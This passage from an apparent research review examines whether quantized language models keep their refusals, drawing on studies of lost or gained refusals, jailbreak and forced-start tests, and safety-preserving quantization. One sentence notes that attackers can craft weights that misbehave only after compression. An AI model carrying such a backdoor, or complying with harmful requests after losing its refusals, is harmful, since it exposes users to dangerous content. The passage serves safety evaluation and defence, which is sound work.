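All these limits depend on the distance between distributions over whole responses, but compression studies usually report distances for single tokens. Suppose the copy has a 1 percent chance at every step of picking a token the original would never pick. The overlap at each step is 0.99, which meets the threshold that Helcig and colleagues call distribution-lossless. Over 100 tokens, the overlap falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the distance between the response distributions is about 0.63, which gives almost no protection against harm. To keep the distance below 0.01 for a 100-token response in this example, the per-token distance would have to be about 0.0001.

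The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, as long as the tester averages over responses sampled from the model whose probabilities weight the divergence. For Llama-3.1-8B, Helcig and colleagues measured 0.0001 nats per token with 8-bit weights and 0.0277 with 4-bit weights. If those figures held throughout a 100-token response to a harmful prompt, the totals would be 0.01 and 2.77 nats. An original harm rate of 0.1 percent could rise to about 1.4 percent in the 8-bit copy and 94 percent in the 4-bit copy. There is no reason to think the 4-bit copy is anywhere near that bad, but the measured divergence cannot rule it out.

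A tester can estimate the divergence for whole responses directly by sampling responses from the copy, calculating the probability of each complete response under both models, and averaging the logarithm of the ratio. Some guarantees already use whole responses. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which tries to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text, builds on a condition that limits the total divergence from a model trained only on permissively licensed text, for every prompt and every response length up to a maximum. Per-token averages are much easier to obtain, but as Felicio notes, they do not measure how changes build up when a model writes freely.

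### Ordinary text and harmful prompts

A distance measured on one prompt limits harm only on that prompt. The 15 prompts that Helcig and colleagues used to compare token choices included requests for a cookie recipe, a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* and an explanation of mRNA vaccines, but nothing that a model should refuse. Felicio used mathematics problems, exam questions, Wikipedia text and code. Qamar and colleagues used benchmark questions and tested base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse requests.

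A compressed model could match the original on harmless prompts and still differ on harmful ones, such as questions about nerve agents. The average distance between the two models' outputs over a mixture of prompts limits the average change in harm over that mixture, but this is little help if harmful requests are rare in it. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful and distance is measured from 0 to 1. If the compressed model behaved completely differently on every harmful prompt and identically on the rest, the average distance would be only 0.001.

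Even among ordinary texts, the same KL divergence can correspond to different numbers of changed tokens. Felicio measured how often the most probable token changed for a given amount of KL divergence. For a single model, this rate varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 depending on the text. Total variation predicted the number of changed tokens more consistently.

### Averages and the first few tokens

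Averaging the overlap between two models' next-token probabilities across positions can hide a difference in whether they refuse. Suppose the original model answers a harmful request with a 100-token refusal that always starts with "I", and the compressed copy always starts with "Sure". The tester feeds the original's refusal to both models and compares their probabilities at each position. The overlap is 0 at the first position. At the other 99, the text so far starts with "I", and the copy gives the same probabilities as the original, so the overlap is 1. The average is 0.99. But in use the copy continues from its own "Sure", so it could comply every time.

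Real compressed models are unlikely to fail so cleanly, but refusal does depend heavily on the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this for Llama 2 and Gemma models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1 percent of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

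The opening of a reply also largely determined the rest. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", without changing the model, that rate fell to 2.1 percent. They also trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples. After six steps, its rate of harmful replies had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and the probabilities of the first tokens had changed most.

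Training teaches a model little about refusing after the start of a response. People rarely write example refusals that begin with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing, and a model that opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, its later tokens are less informative for learning, so training mostly changes the start. The decisive token can come after the first one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that refusals typically become recognizable within the first 20 tokens.

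Compression can also turn a refusal into compliance within the first few tokens of a reply. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights unchanged and quantized the cache in which a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 465 requests that it had previously refused, and all 465 replies differed from the originals from the first token. Mistral-7B complied with 50 requests that it had previously refused, and 82 percent of those replies diverged from the originals within ten tokens.

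A tester could therefore report the distance at the first few tokens of replies to harmful prompts instead of averaging it over whole texts. This would be a better check for such models, but not for every model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before producing a token that marks its decision. In that model, safety training has the most effect around the decision token rather than at the start. Compression can also change the middle of a response most. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a reasoning model with a 3-bit copy and found that they diverged most at words such as "Wait" and "But", where the reasoning may change course.

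Two compressed models can also differ from the original by the same amount on average but have very different accuracy. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that produced the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats on school mathematics problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One pruned model lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy, while the other gained 4.8.

### Refusals that survive rewording

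If a compressed model's response distribution is close to the original's, its harm rate must be close too, but two models can have the same harm rate and very different response distributions. Suppose the original answers every harmful request with "I can't help with that" and the compressed model answers every one with "Sorry, but no." Both harm rates are zero, but the models have no response in common, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, and the KL divergence is infinite.

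Kaya's 8-bit builds are a milder example. Most of their replies were worded differently, but the rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. A large distance therefore shows only that some behavior changed. The change might even reduce harm; the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, although it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

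Equivalence is demanding because it requires certifying every property at once. A total variation distance of at most 0.01 means that, for every possible set of responses, the two models' probabilities differ by at most one percentage point. The harmful responses are one such set, and the responses that begin with "Sorry" are another. A copy that begins responses with "Sorry" much more often than the original therefore fails the test, even if that difference doesn't matter to anyone.

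A guarantee that a compressed model keeps every property of the original also covers the bad ones. If the original complies with 30 percent of harmful requests, a copy within a distance of 0.01 must comply with at least 29 percent of them. A perfect copy also keeps weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. Qi and colleagues tested chat models that almost never gave harmful answers to plain requests, but did so more than half the time when given enough of a harmful answer to continue. Lossless copies would refuse the same plain requests and fail under the same attack.

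## Experiments on whether output similarity predicts refusal

Developers usually check a compressed model by comparing its answers with reference answers or by calculating how much probability it gives to ordinary text. These checks take less computation than comparing its response distribution on harmful prompts with the original model's, which requires sampling many responses. Several recent experiments test whether compressed models that pass such checks still refuse what the original refused.

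### Text quality in 45 quantized builds

Kadadekar compared text quality and refusal in quantized builds of six models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, the largest with about 7 billion weights. Eleven builds used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits, and the other 34 were GGUF files, the format that Ollama runs, at precisions from about 8 bits down to 2. Each build answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety. The main quality measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to score how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning.

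Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline but its refusal rate is at least 10 points below. Nine builds met this definition:

| Build | Change in text quality | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
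| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

These quality scores do not show that the builds' outputs stayed similar to the original's. BERTScore measures closeness to a reference answer. A rise of 8 points means the answers changed a great deal. The Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B builds are better evidence about similarity, because their scores barely changed while refusal fell by 12 to 23 points.

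Seven of the nine builds used AWQ or GPTQ, and none used Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format. When a judge model labeled the replies, refusal changed by up to 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ, but by at most 2.7 points in the six Q4_K_M builds. However, Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama and the others in separate AWQ and GPTQ software, so the difference could come from the rounding method, the software, or both. Rounding a model's weights would not normally improve its text by 8 points, so differences in software or prompt formatting may explain part of the largest changes.

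Kadadekar also calculated the correlations between several measures of quality and safety across the builds of each model. All 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, a pairing would have mixed signs across six models 97 percent of the time by chance. The result is consistent with a quality score that carries no information about safety, but it does not show that the relationship truly reverses from one model to another.

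Changes in the wording of refusals were more informative. In builds that had lost refusals, the remaining ones tended to be longer and have more varied openings. The correlation between the growth in distinct openings and the change in refusal rate was −0.78. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It tracks how common the most frequent opening is, how many distinct openings there are, how evenly the refusals are spread among them, and how long the refusals are. The index scales each feature's change from the baseline to between 0 and 1 and weights it by the strength of its correlation with lost refusals.

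With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all nine hidden dangers and a tenth, borderline build, and placed 23 of the 45 builds in a low-risk group. Using only the number of distinct openings would have flagged nine of those ten. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 builds. Recalculating the weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, but this did not test the choice of features or cutoff, and Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index before using it elsewhere. The index also saves little work, because a tester needs the model's replies to harmful requests to calculate it and could count the refusals in those replies instead.

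### Perplexity with a quantized cache

Xu and colleagues tested 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, quantizing the cache and not the weights. They compared refusal with perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over all tokens in a reference text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If the copy's perplexity is 1.03 times the original's, −ln p rose by an average of ln 1.03, or about 0.03 nats per token.

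That was the ratio for Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache, yet the model complied with 15.2 percent of the requests it had previously refused. This figure counts only lost refusals. The original refused 328 of 520 harmful requests (63.1 percent) and the copy refused 322 (61.9 percent). Since the copy lost 50 refusals, it must have gained 44 new ones, which offset most of the loss. The 50 lost refusals still matter to someone who needs the copy to refuse particular requests, but they are not evidence of a general collapse in refusal.

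Other models lost far more refusals. The table shows the perplexity ratio and refusal rate for some of them on the same 520 requests:

| Model and cache | Perplexity ratio | Refusal rate, original | Refusal rate, copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 1.03 | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 1.26 | 91.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 4.8 | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | 4.9 | 96.9% | 55.8% |
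| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 9.1 | 93.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 6,900 | 99.0% | 10.0% |

Every drop in refusal of more than 20 points came with at least a 4.9-fold rise in perplexity, so even a crude perplexity check would have caught the worst failures. A lenient check could have missed Yi-1.5-9B, which lost 17 points of refusal with a perplexity ratio of only 1.26. Perplexity did not predict whether refusal would rise or fall. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same perplexity ratio, but one refused slightly more than before and the other lost over 40 points.

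Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to the range of values in each channel, meaning each position in the lists of numbers that the cache stores. A few channels have much larger values than the rest. If all channels share a 4-bit grid covering a range of 30 units, the grid's 15 steps are 2 units each, and every value between −0.9 and 0.9 rounds to zero. This rounding erases the information refusal depends on if it is in channels with small values, but most of it survives if it is in the large channels.

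Giving each channel its own grid can repair the first kind of damage. The variance of a rounding error grows with the square of the step size, so if the channels that matter for refusal have range r and the shared grid has range R, separate grids cut the mean squared error in those channels by 1 − r²/R². For r = 3 and R = 30, that is 99 percent. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) attributes the differences between models to how developers trained them to chat rather than to their architecture.

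Changing how the cache is quantized can restore refusals even when it increases the cache's total error. Keys are one of the two kinds of vector in the cache, and KIVI, an existing quantizer, gives each of their channels its own grid. For Qwen-2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache, KIVI reduced the share of lost refusals from 90.3 to 13.8 percent, although the mean squared error of the stored values rose from 0.59 to 0.78. For Phi-3.5-mini with a 2-bit cache, the share fell from 98 to 46 percent while the error doubled. In both cases, a developer who picked the cache format with the lower average error would have picked the less safe one. But this finding concerns errors inside the model rather than differences in its outputs. Qwen's ordinary text had collapsed along with its refusals, so KIVI probably made its outputs more like the original model's.

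### The 8-bit build as a baseline for noise

The 50 lost refusals in Mistral-7B are hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would have changed anyway, so Kaya used the 8-bit builds as a baseline. Because those builds changed 3 to 10 percent of verdicts while the rate of harmful replies held steady, a similar share of changed verdicts in a 4-bit build does not by itself indicate damage.

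The 4-bit builds changed 18.0 percent of verdicts in Qwen2.5-3B, 18.5 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and 8.0 percent in Qwen3-4B, about twice as many as the 8-bit builds. Kaya used greedy decoding for these tests, and sampling itself makes verdicts vary. When Kaya sampled twice from the original Llama-3.2-3B, the verdicts differed on 18.9 percent of prompts. They differed on only slightly more, 19.4 percent, when one run came from the original and the other from the 4-bit build. For Qwen2.5-3B the figures were 15.1 and 18.1 percent, and repeated runs showed that the 4-bit build's verdicts also varied more from run to run than the original's.

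An 8-bit version is a useful baseline only if it still refuses about as often as the original model. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.2 percent of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache that used evenly spaced values. When they ran the model in vLLM, a widely used serving program, with an 8-bit format that keeps only two bits for each number's significant digits, it lost 30.3 percent. With another 8-bit format that keeps three, it lost 7.1 percent.

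### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya's experiments also come closer than the other two to testing output similarity. To measure closeness, Kaya took the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts and calculated how much less likely they were under the compressed model, in nats per token. The replies were generated by greedy decoding rather than sampling, so the figures are related to KL divergence but are not estimates of it.

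There were two tests of safety. In the forced start, Kaya supplied a compliant opening, as in the 8-bit comparison, and measured how often each model continued into harmful content. In the free start, each model wrote its own reply to 400 jailbreak prompts. The table shows how the default 4-bit builds changed the compliance rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Likelihood loss, nats per token | Forced start | Free start |
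|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.144 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.038 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.138 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the shifts of +6.2 and −10.3 points are statistically significant. A judge model produced the verdicts. Based on Kaya's own labels, the first shift was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. In the same tests, the 8-bit builds of the same two models changed the rate by only +0.7 and −1.3 points.

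Llama-3.2-3B's replies to harmless prompts stayed closest to the original model's, but its behavior on jailbreaks changed the most. Qwen3-4B's likelihood loss was more than three times as large as Llama-3.2-3B's, but its results didn't clearly change in either test. Likelihood loss also failed to rank builds of a single model correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4, another 4-bit format, had the largest likelihood loss, 0.265 nats, but forced-start compliance fell by only 0.7 points. MXFP4 also had the largest loss in Llama-3.2-3B, where compliance with jailbreaks fell by 16 points.

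The results also depended on how the replies began. When Kaya started the replies to jailbreak prompts with a short, generic, agreeable opening, Llama-3.2-3B's shift almost disappeared (−1.3 points). Qwen2.5-3B's shift was smaller with a generic opening than with one from a version of the model altered to comply. A tester who tried only one setting would have concluded that one of these two builds was unchanged.

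Kaya first ran the test on 200 other jailbreak prompts, then repeated it on the 400 new ones. On the first set, Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10 points, which looked as convincing as Llama's 14.5-point fall. On the new prompts, Qwen3-4B's rise shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant, while Llama's compliance still fell by 10.3 points. Testing many builds and reporting only the largest changes would produce some false alarms like the Qwen3-4B result.

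### Different errors of the same size

Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding might make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less so, which would explain both shifts. To test this, Kaya built models whose weights differed from the original's by the same amount as the 4-bit build's did, but in a different pattern.

Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error, so that the 4-bit build has weights W + E. If a weight of 0.37 rounds to 0.40, its error is +0.03. A mirror build, W − E, would use 0.34 instead. Three other builds shuffled the errors among the 64 weights in each group, and three more replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. Kaya also scaled the real error to half and twice its size. These changes to the weights shifted compliance by the following numbers of percentage points:

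| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Shuffled or random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Mirror image of the error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random errors shifted the models in both directions and nearly canceled out on average, while the real rounding error shifted each model further than any of them did. Reversing the real error reversed the direction of the estimated shift, and enlarging it enlarged the shift almost in proportion. Kaya concludes that each shift came from the specific rounding error, not from its size.

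The evidence is clearer for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Two of the three shuffled errors also lowered Llama's compliance, by 6.0 and 7.3 points, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift may not depend on the sign of the error. Six random errors are too few to show how often a shift as large as 10 points would occur by chance.

A change to a model that is too small for most likelihood checks to catch can still alter refusal. Kaya tested a version of Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error of the full 4-bit build. Its likelihood loss was only 0.005 nats per token, about an eighth of the full 4-bit build's loss and a sixth of the perplexity change in Mistral-7B. Yet its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. No real quantizer produces this model. The result does not contradict the mathematical limits on harm,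 because Kaya measured likelihood on harmless prompts and refusal on harmful ones.

Kaya found that two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave differently, as expected if the pattern of the error matters. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start compliance by 4.8 points, much like the default build, but did not reproduce Llama's fall on jailbreaks. Q4_K_M changed many verdicts but had no clear net effect on either model. Its extra bits do not explain the lack of a clear net effect on Qwen2.5-3B, because another build with the same 5.0 bits per weight raised compliance by 4.1 points.

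Kaya and Kadadekar agree about Q4_K_M but not about AWQ and GPTQ. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B refused over 20 points less often than the baseline. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ build's compliance rose by 1.0 point, well within the margin of error, and the GPTQ build's fell by 5.2 points. Kadadekar used direct harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, and they used different software to make and run the builds. Nobody has repeated one study's test on the other's files, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

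These shifts are all unintended effects of rounding, but an attacker can also construct weights so that the model behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after compression.

### Builds that barely change or refuse more

4-bit compression does not usually cause large losses of refusal. With a 4-bit cache, 10 of the 11 models Xu and colleagues tested stayed within 5 percentage points of their original refusal rate on the 520 harmful requests, and three of those 10 refused slightly more often. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, though the 72-billion-weight model from the same family refused 98.8 percent of the requests before compression and 99.0 percent after. Kadadekar's Q4_K_M builds were similarly stable.

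Some models refuse more after compression. On another set of 320 harmful requests, a 3-bit cache raised refusal from 65.3 to 76.6 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.4 to 78.1 percent in Mistral-Small-24B. But it also raised refusal of safe requests that sounded dangerous, from 7.6 to 30.4 percent in Llama and from 12.0 to 22.4 percent in Mistral-Small. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B likewise refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

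With a 2-bit cache, a model can refuse more safe requests while also complying with more unsafe ones. Yi-1.5-9B went from refusing 2 percent of safe requests to refusing 85 percent, and it complied with 55 percent of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. A test that used only unsafe requests would miss the increase in refusals of safe ones.

Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a 4-bit copy has either kept or lost its refusals. The original model's outputs may help predict which requests are at risk. Kaya cites a 2026 study by Razan and Shivam, who found that the refusals most likely to break were those that were weakest in the original model, as measured by first-token probabilities.

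### The refusal direction inside the model

Researchers can also check a compressed copy by looking for the internal mechanism behind refusal. At each step, a language model represents its intermediate results as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in this space. Harmful requests move the point along this direction, and the model largely stops refusing if the point's component in that direction is removed.

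Quantization barely changed the direction itself. Kadadekar calculated it separately for the AWQ and GPTQ builds and compared it with the original model's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was above 0.97 in every build, including those that lost more than 60 points of refusal. Kadadekar also examined the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Their quantization errors were 1.39 times as large as those of other neurons, but this ratio was the same in dangerous and harmless builds. Neither measurement could be used to identify the builds that had stopped refusing.

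A copy might keep the original's refusal direction but move less far along it when it reads a harmful request. Kaya measured this by projecting each model's state onto that direction just before the model continued its reply. In the forced start, the projection for 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B was 0.80 units lower than the original's, which fits its greater compliance. The mirror build's projection was 0.13 units higher than the original's. Doubling the rounding error lowered the projection further, to 2.16 units below the original's.

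But the projection fell almost as far in some builds that did not become more compliant. It fell by 0.61 units with MXFP4 and by 0.66 with one of the random errors. On jailbreak prompts, it fell by 1.42 units in the default 4-bit build, more than in the forced start, yet compliance did not clearly change. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the rounding error reduced compliance the most but moved the projection toward less refusal. A change along this direction may be part of how rounding affects refusal, but a certificate still requires testing the replies.

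### Compressing with a safety objective

If output similarity and safety are partly separate, developers should be able to improve a copy's safety without making its outputs more like the original's. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, tried this with models whose weights and intermediate values both had 4 bits. Their method does not retrain the weights. Before rounding, it multiplies a layer's weights W by a matrix T and the layer's input X by the inverse of T:

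WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

Without rounding, the output is the same for every T, but the errors from rounding WT and T⁻¹X depend on T. Optimizing T is therefore a way to choose among rounding errors, which is useful if, as Kaya found, errors of the same size can affect refusal differently.

Quantizers of this kind usually choose T to minimize reconstruction error, the difference between the original's outputs and the copy's. Wee and colleagues used two reference models instead: the chat model that they wanted to compress, and the base model from before it learned to chat and refuse. Their loss is

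L = KL(chat ‖ copy) − 0.75 × KL(base ‖ copy)

The first term moves the copy closer to the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second moves the copy away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. The method needs only 128 samples of ordinary text and no harmful prompts.

This loss does not simply reward a close match. Suppose the next token is "Sure" with probability 0.50 in the base model and 0.05 in the chat model, and let q be its probability in the copy. If both terms cover the whole vocabulary, the part of the loss that depends on q is

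−(0.05 − 0.75 × 0.50) ln q = 0.325 ln q

This keeps falling as q approaches zero, so the loss rewards a copy in which "Sure" is rarer than in the original. The same calculation shows that the whole-vocabulary loss has no minimum when the weight is 1 instead of 0.75, although Wee and colleagues argue that it is smallest when the copy matches the chat model exactly. When they tested that version, perplexity rose to about 69,000. Restricting the terms to 500 tokens prevented this.

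The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B quantized with four objectives in the same software. The safety score is the percentage of correct answers on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The original model scored 62.6.

| Objective | Mean squared output error | Perplexity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.437 | 8.37 | 57.2 |
| KL divergence | 0.449 | 8.28 | 58.0 |
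| KL divergence, most probable tokens only | 0.457 | 8.29 | 57.5 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.456 | 8.41 | 60.1 |

The contrastive loss recovered about half of the lost safety score, although it produced a larger output error than squared error or plain KL divergence and the highest perplexity of the four. On this benchmark, safety partly recovered even though output similarity did not. But the gain is small and sensitive to the settings. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.75, the score was 58.1, almost the same as with plain KL divergence. On Qwen2-7B, the method scored 66.8, compared with 66.5 for the best existing method.

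SafetyBench also tests whether a model recognizes the safe answer, not whether it refuses harmful requests, so a compressed model could pick the right option and still explain how to make a nerve agent. Wee and colleagues did test Qwen2-7B on harmful requests, and found the contrastive loss gave the best combination of safety score and resistance to attack.

A model can also be repaired after quantization. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, first measured how much four quantization methods reduced safety. They tested AWQ with an attack that varies the sampling settings. Quantizing Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits raised the attack's success rate from 29.8 to 42.4 percent, while the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, fell only from 6.65 to 6.51 out of 10.

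The other three methods train the model further as they quantize it. When Chen and colleagues gave each method only ten harmless examples, the share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.3 percent to between 16.9 and 42.3 percent at 4 bits. The share was nearly as high at 8 bits, between 15.1 and 41.7 percent, which suggests that the extra training did more damage than the rounding. With ten harmful examples instead, the 4-bit share rose to between 71 and 85 percent. Helpfulness scores stayed close to the original model's throughout.

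Chen and colleagues repair a compressed model by training it on pairs of better and worse responses, which the original model helps create. They use direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and change only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this restores safety to the original's level while keeping the compressed model useful. *Q-realign* (2026) has a similar aim but combines the safety training with quantization instead of adding it afterward.

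*Q-resafe* uses preference training, which rewards the copy for favoring a safe response over an unsafe one. The copy can do that without matching the original's probabilities, whereas reconstruction error penalizes every departure from the original's outputs, including a refusal in different words. Chen and colleagues measure success by attack rates and helpfulness scores, not by distance from the original, so their results do not show whether the repaired copies also became more similar to it.

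## Writing refusal, harmlessness and honesty as checkable properties

A developer who wants a compressed model to keep refusing harmful requests, even if the wording of its refusals changes, must first define what counts as a refusal. The requirement "the compressed model still refuses harmful requests" doesn't specify which requests to test, which decoding method to use, or how many failures are acceptable. A specification sets these details before testing starts.

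### The parts of a specification

A specification has four parts. For the nerve-agent request, they could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 rewordings of the request, each combined at random with one of 50 system prompts |
| Decoding rule | Random sampling at temperature 1, up to 500 tokens |
| Oracle | Accepts a response unless it gives an ingredient, quantity or step needed to make the agent |
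| Requirement | For every prompt, the response is acceptable with a probability of at least 99.9 percent |

System prompts are instructions that an operator places before the user's text. At temperature 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities without adjusting them.

The oracle is a fixed procedure that checks whether a response satisfies the property. Wadhwa and colleagues accept any procedure that always gives the same verdict on the same complete response, from a text search to a language model judge that runs without randomness. They point out that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so a guarantee covers only what the chosen oracle checks. The oracle must be applied to the complete response because one that begins "I can't help with that" could continue with "but a chemist would start by". In their experiments, they treat a response as complete after 16 or 32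 tokens, so the results don't cover harmful text that comes later.

The decoding rule may have to specify how the server batches requests. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) sent 520 harmful requests to SmolLM2-1.7B twice, using greedy decoding and batches of eight, and changed only the order of the requests between runs. The uncompressed model gave identical replies to 92 percent of the requests, and one refusal verdict changed. With a common 8-bit method that also rounds intermediate values, only 4 percent of the replies were identical, and 35 verdicts changed.

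The requirement can take several forms. Let f(p) be the probability that the model gives an unacceptable response to prompt p:

f(p) = Σ P(response | p), summed over all responses that the oracle rejects

| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| No unacceptable response | f(p) = 0 for every prompt |
| A limit for each prompt | f(p) ≤ 0.001 for every prompt |
| A limit on the average | The mean of f(p) over the prompts is at most 0.001 |
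| A limit on the share of bad prompts | f(p) exceeds 0.1 for at most 1 percent of prompts |

The first condition is impossible to meet at temperature 1, because a language model gives every token, and therefore every harmful response, some probability. It makes sense only with greedy decoding or another rule that excludes unlikely tokens. A limit on the average is much easier to meet, but it can hide a serious failure. If 999 prompts never fail and one always does, the average is still 0.001. Wadhwa and colleagues use the last form, so even a prompt they call safe can produce an unacceptable response one time in ten.

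### Refusal

The simplest oracle for refusal searches for phrases such as "I can't". The alternative is to check whether the reply contains anything dangerous. The two can disagree:

| Reply to the nerve-agent request | Refusal phrase | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | No |
| "I can't recommend this, but the first step is …" | Yes | Yes |
| "Chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s …" | No | No |
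| "The first step is …" | No | Yes |

Keyword searches also miss many refusals. Abbas and colleagues searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases. The search found only a third of the refusals that human labelers identified in a sample of 90 replies. One family of models wrote its refusals with a curved apostrophe that did not match the list, and other refusals started after the 200th character. The researchers deliberately included many such cases in the sample, but the search still found only 60 percent of the refusals among the rest. A corrected search found 80 percent of the refusals in the full sample.

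A model can refuse less often without causing more harm. Across eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, refusals measured by the corrected search fell by 4.7 percentage points after 4-bit quantization. Using the human labels, Abbas and colleagues estimate that 2.6 of those points are harmful replies, 1.0 point is replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 points are refusals that the search missed. These estimates assume that, among replies with the same automated labels, the share that was harmful did not change after quantization. If that share fell by 2.6 points, harm did not increase.

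A specification also needs a rule for partial compliance, such as a reply that explains how nerve agents are made but leaves out the quantities. People disagree about such cases. The two annotators in this study sorted replies into four classes, and their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model that refuses everything would pass any test of refusal on harmful requests. The specification therefore needs a second condition, for example:

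- On harmful requests, the model refuses with a probability of at least 99 percent.
- On harmless requests that resemble them, it refuses with a probability of at most 5 percent.

Safe test requests need to resemble harmful ones because a model that refuses every request containing the word "kill" would still answer questions about cookies. The XSTest benchmark has 250 safe requests of this kind, such as how to kill a computer process. In the eight small models, 4-bit quantization raised the average refusal rate on these requests only from 18.6 to 19.1 percent, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kaya found that the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, which had become more compliant with harmful requests, also refused fewer safe ones.

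The second condition can be relative or absolute, like the first. Ferrara measured over-refusal at about 33 percent in the original Qwen3.6-27B and in every compressed build. The compressed builds would pass a test that compares them with the original but fail a fixed limit of 5 percent.

### Harmlessness

Harmlessness depends on what a response contains, so a response can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, a model could answer the nerve-agent request by describing the history of chemical weapons or explaining how to treat poisoning.

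Some harmlessness conditions do not involve a harmful request. In a privacy test by Wadhwa and colleagues, the prompt lists five people's names and email addresses from the public Enron email collection, followed by a sixth name. A response violates the condition if it contains any of 3,294 real addresses, which a text search can check. Invented addresses and gibberish are both acceptable, so a harmlessness specification also needs a condition on usefulness, or a badly damaged copy of the model could pass.

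Once a real address appears in a response, no later token can remove it, which makes the condition easier to check. If a partial response with probability 0.02 already contains an address, the probability of a violation is at least 0.02, and the tester does not need to examine any continuations. Refusal does not work this way, because a reply that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal.

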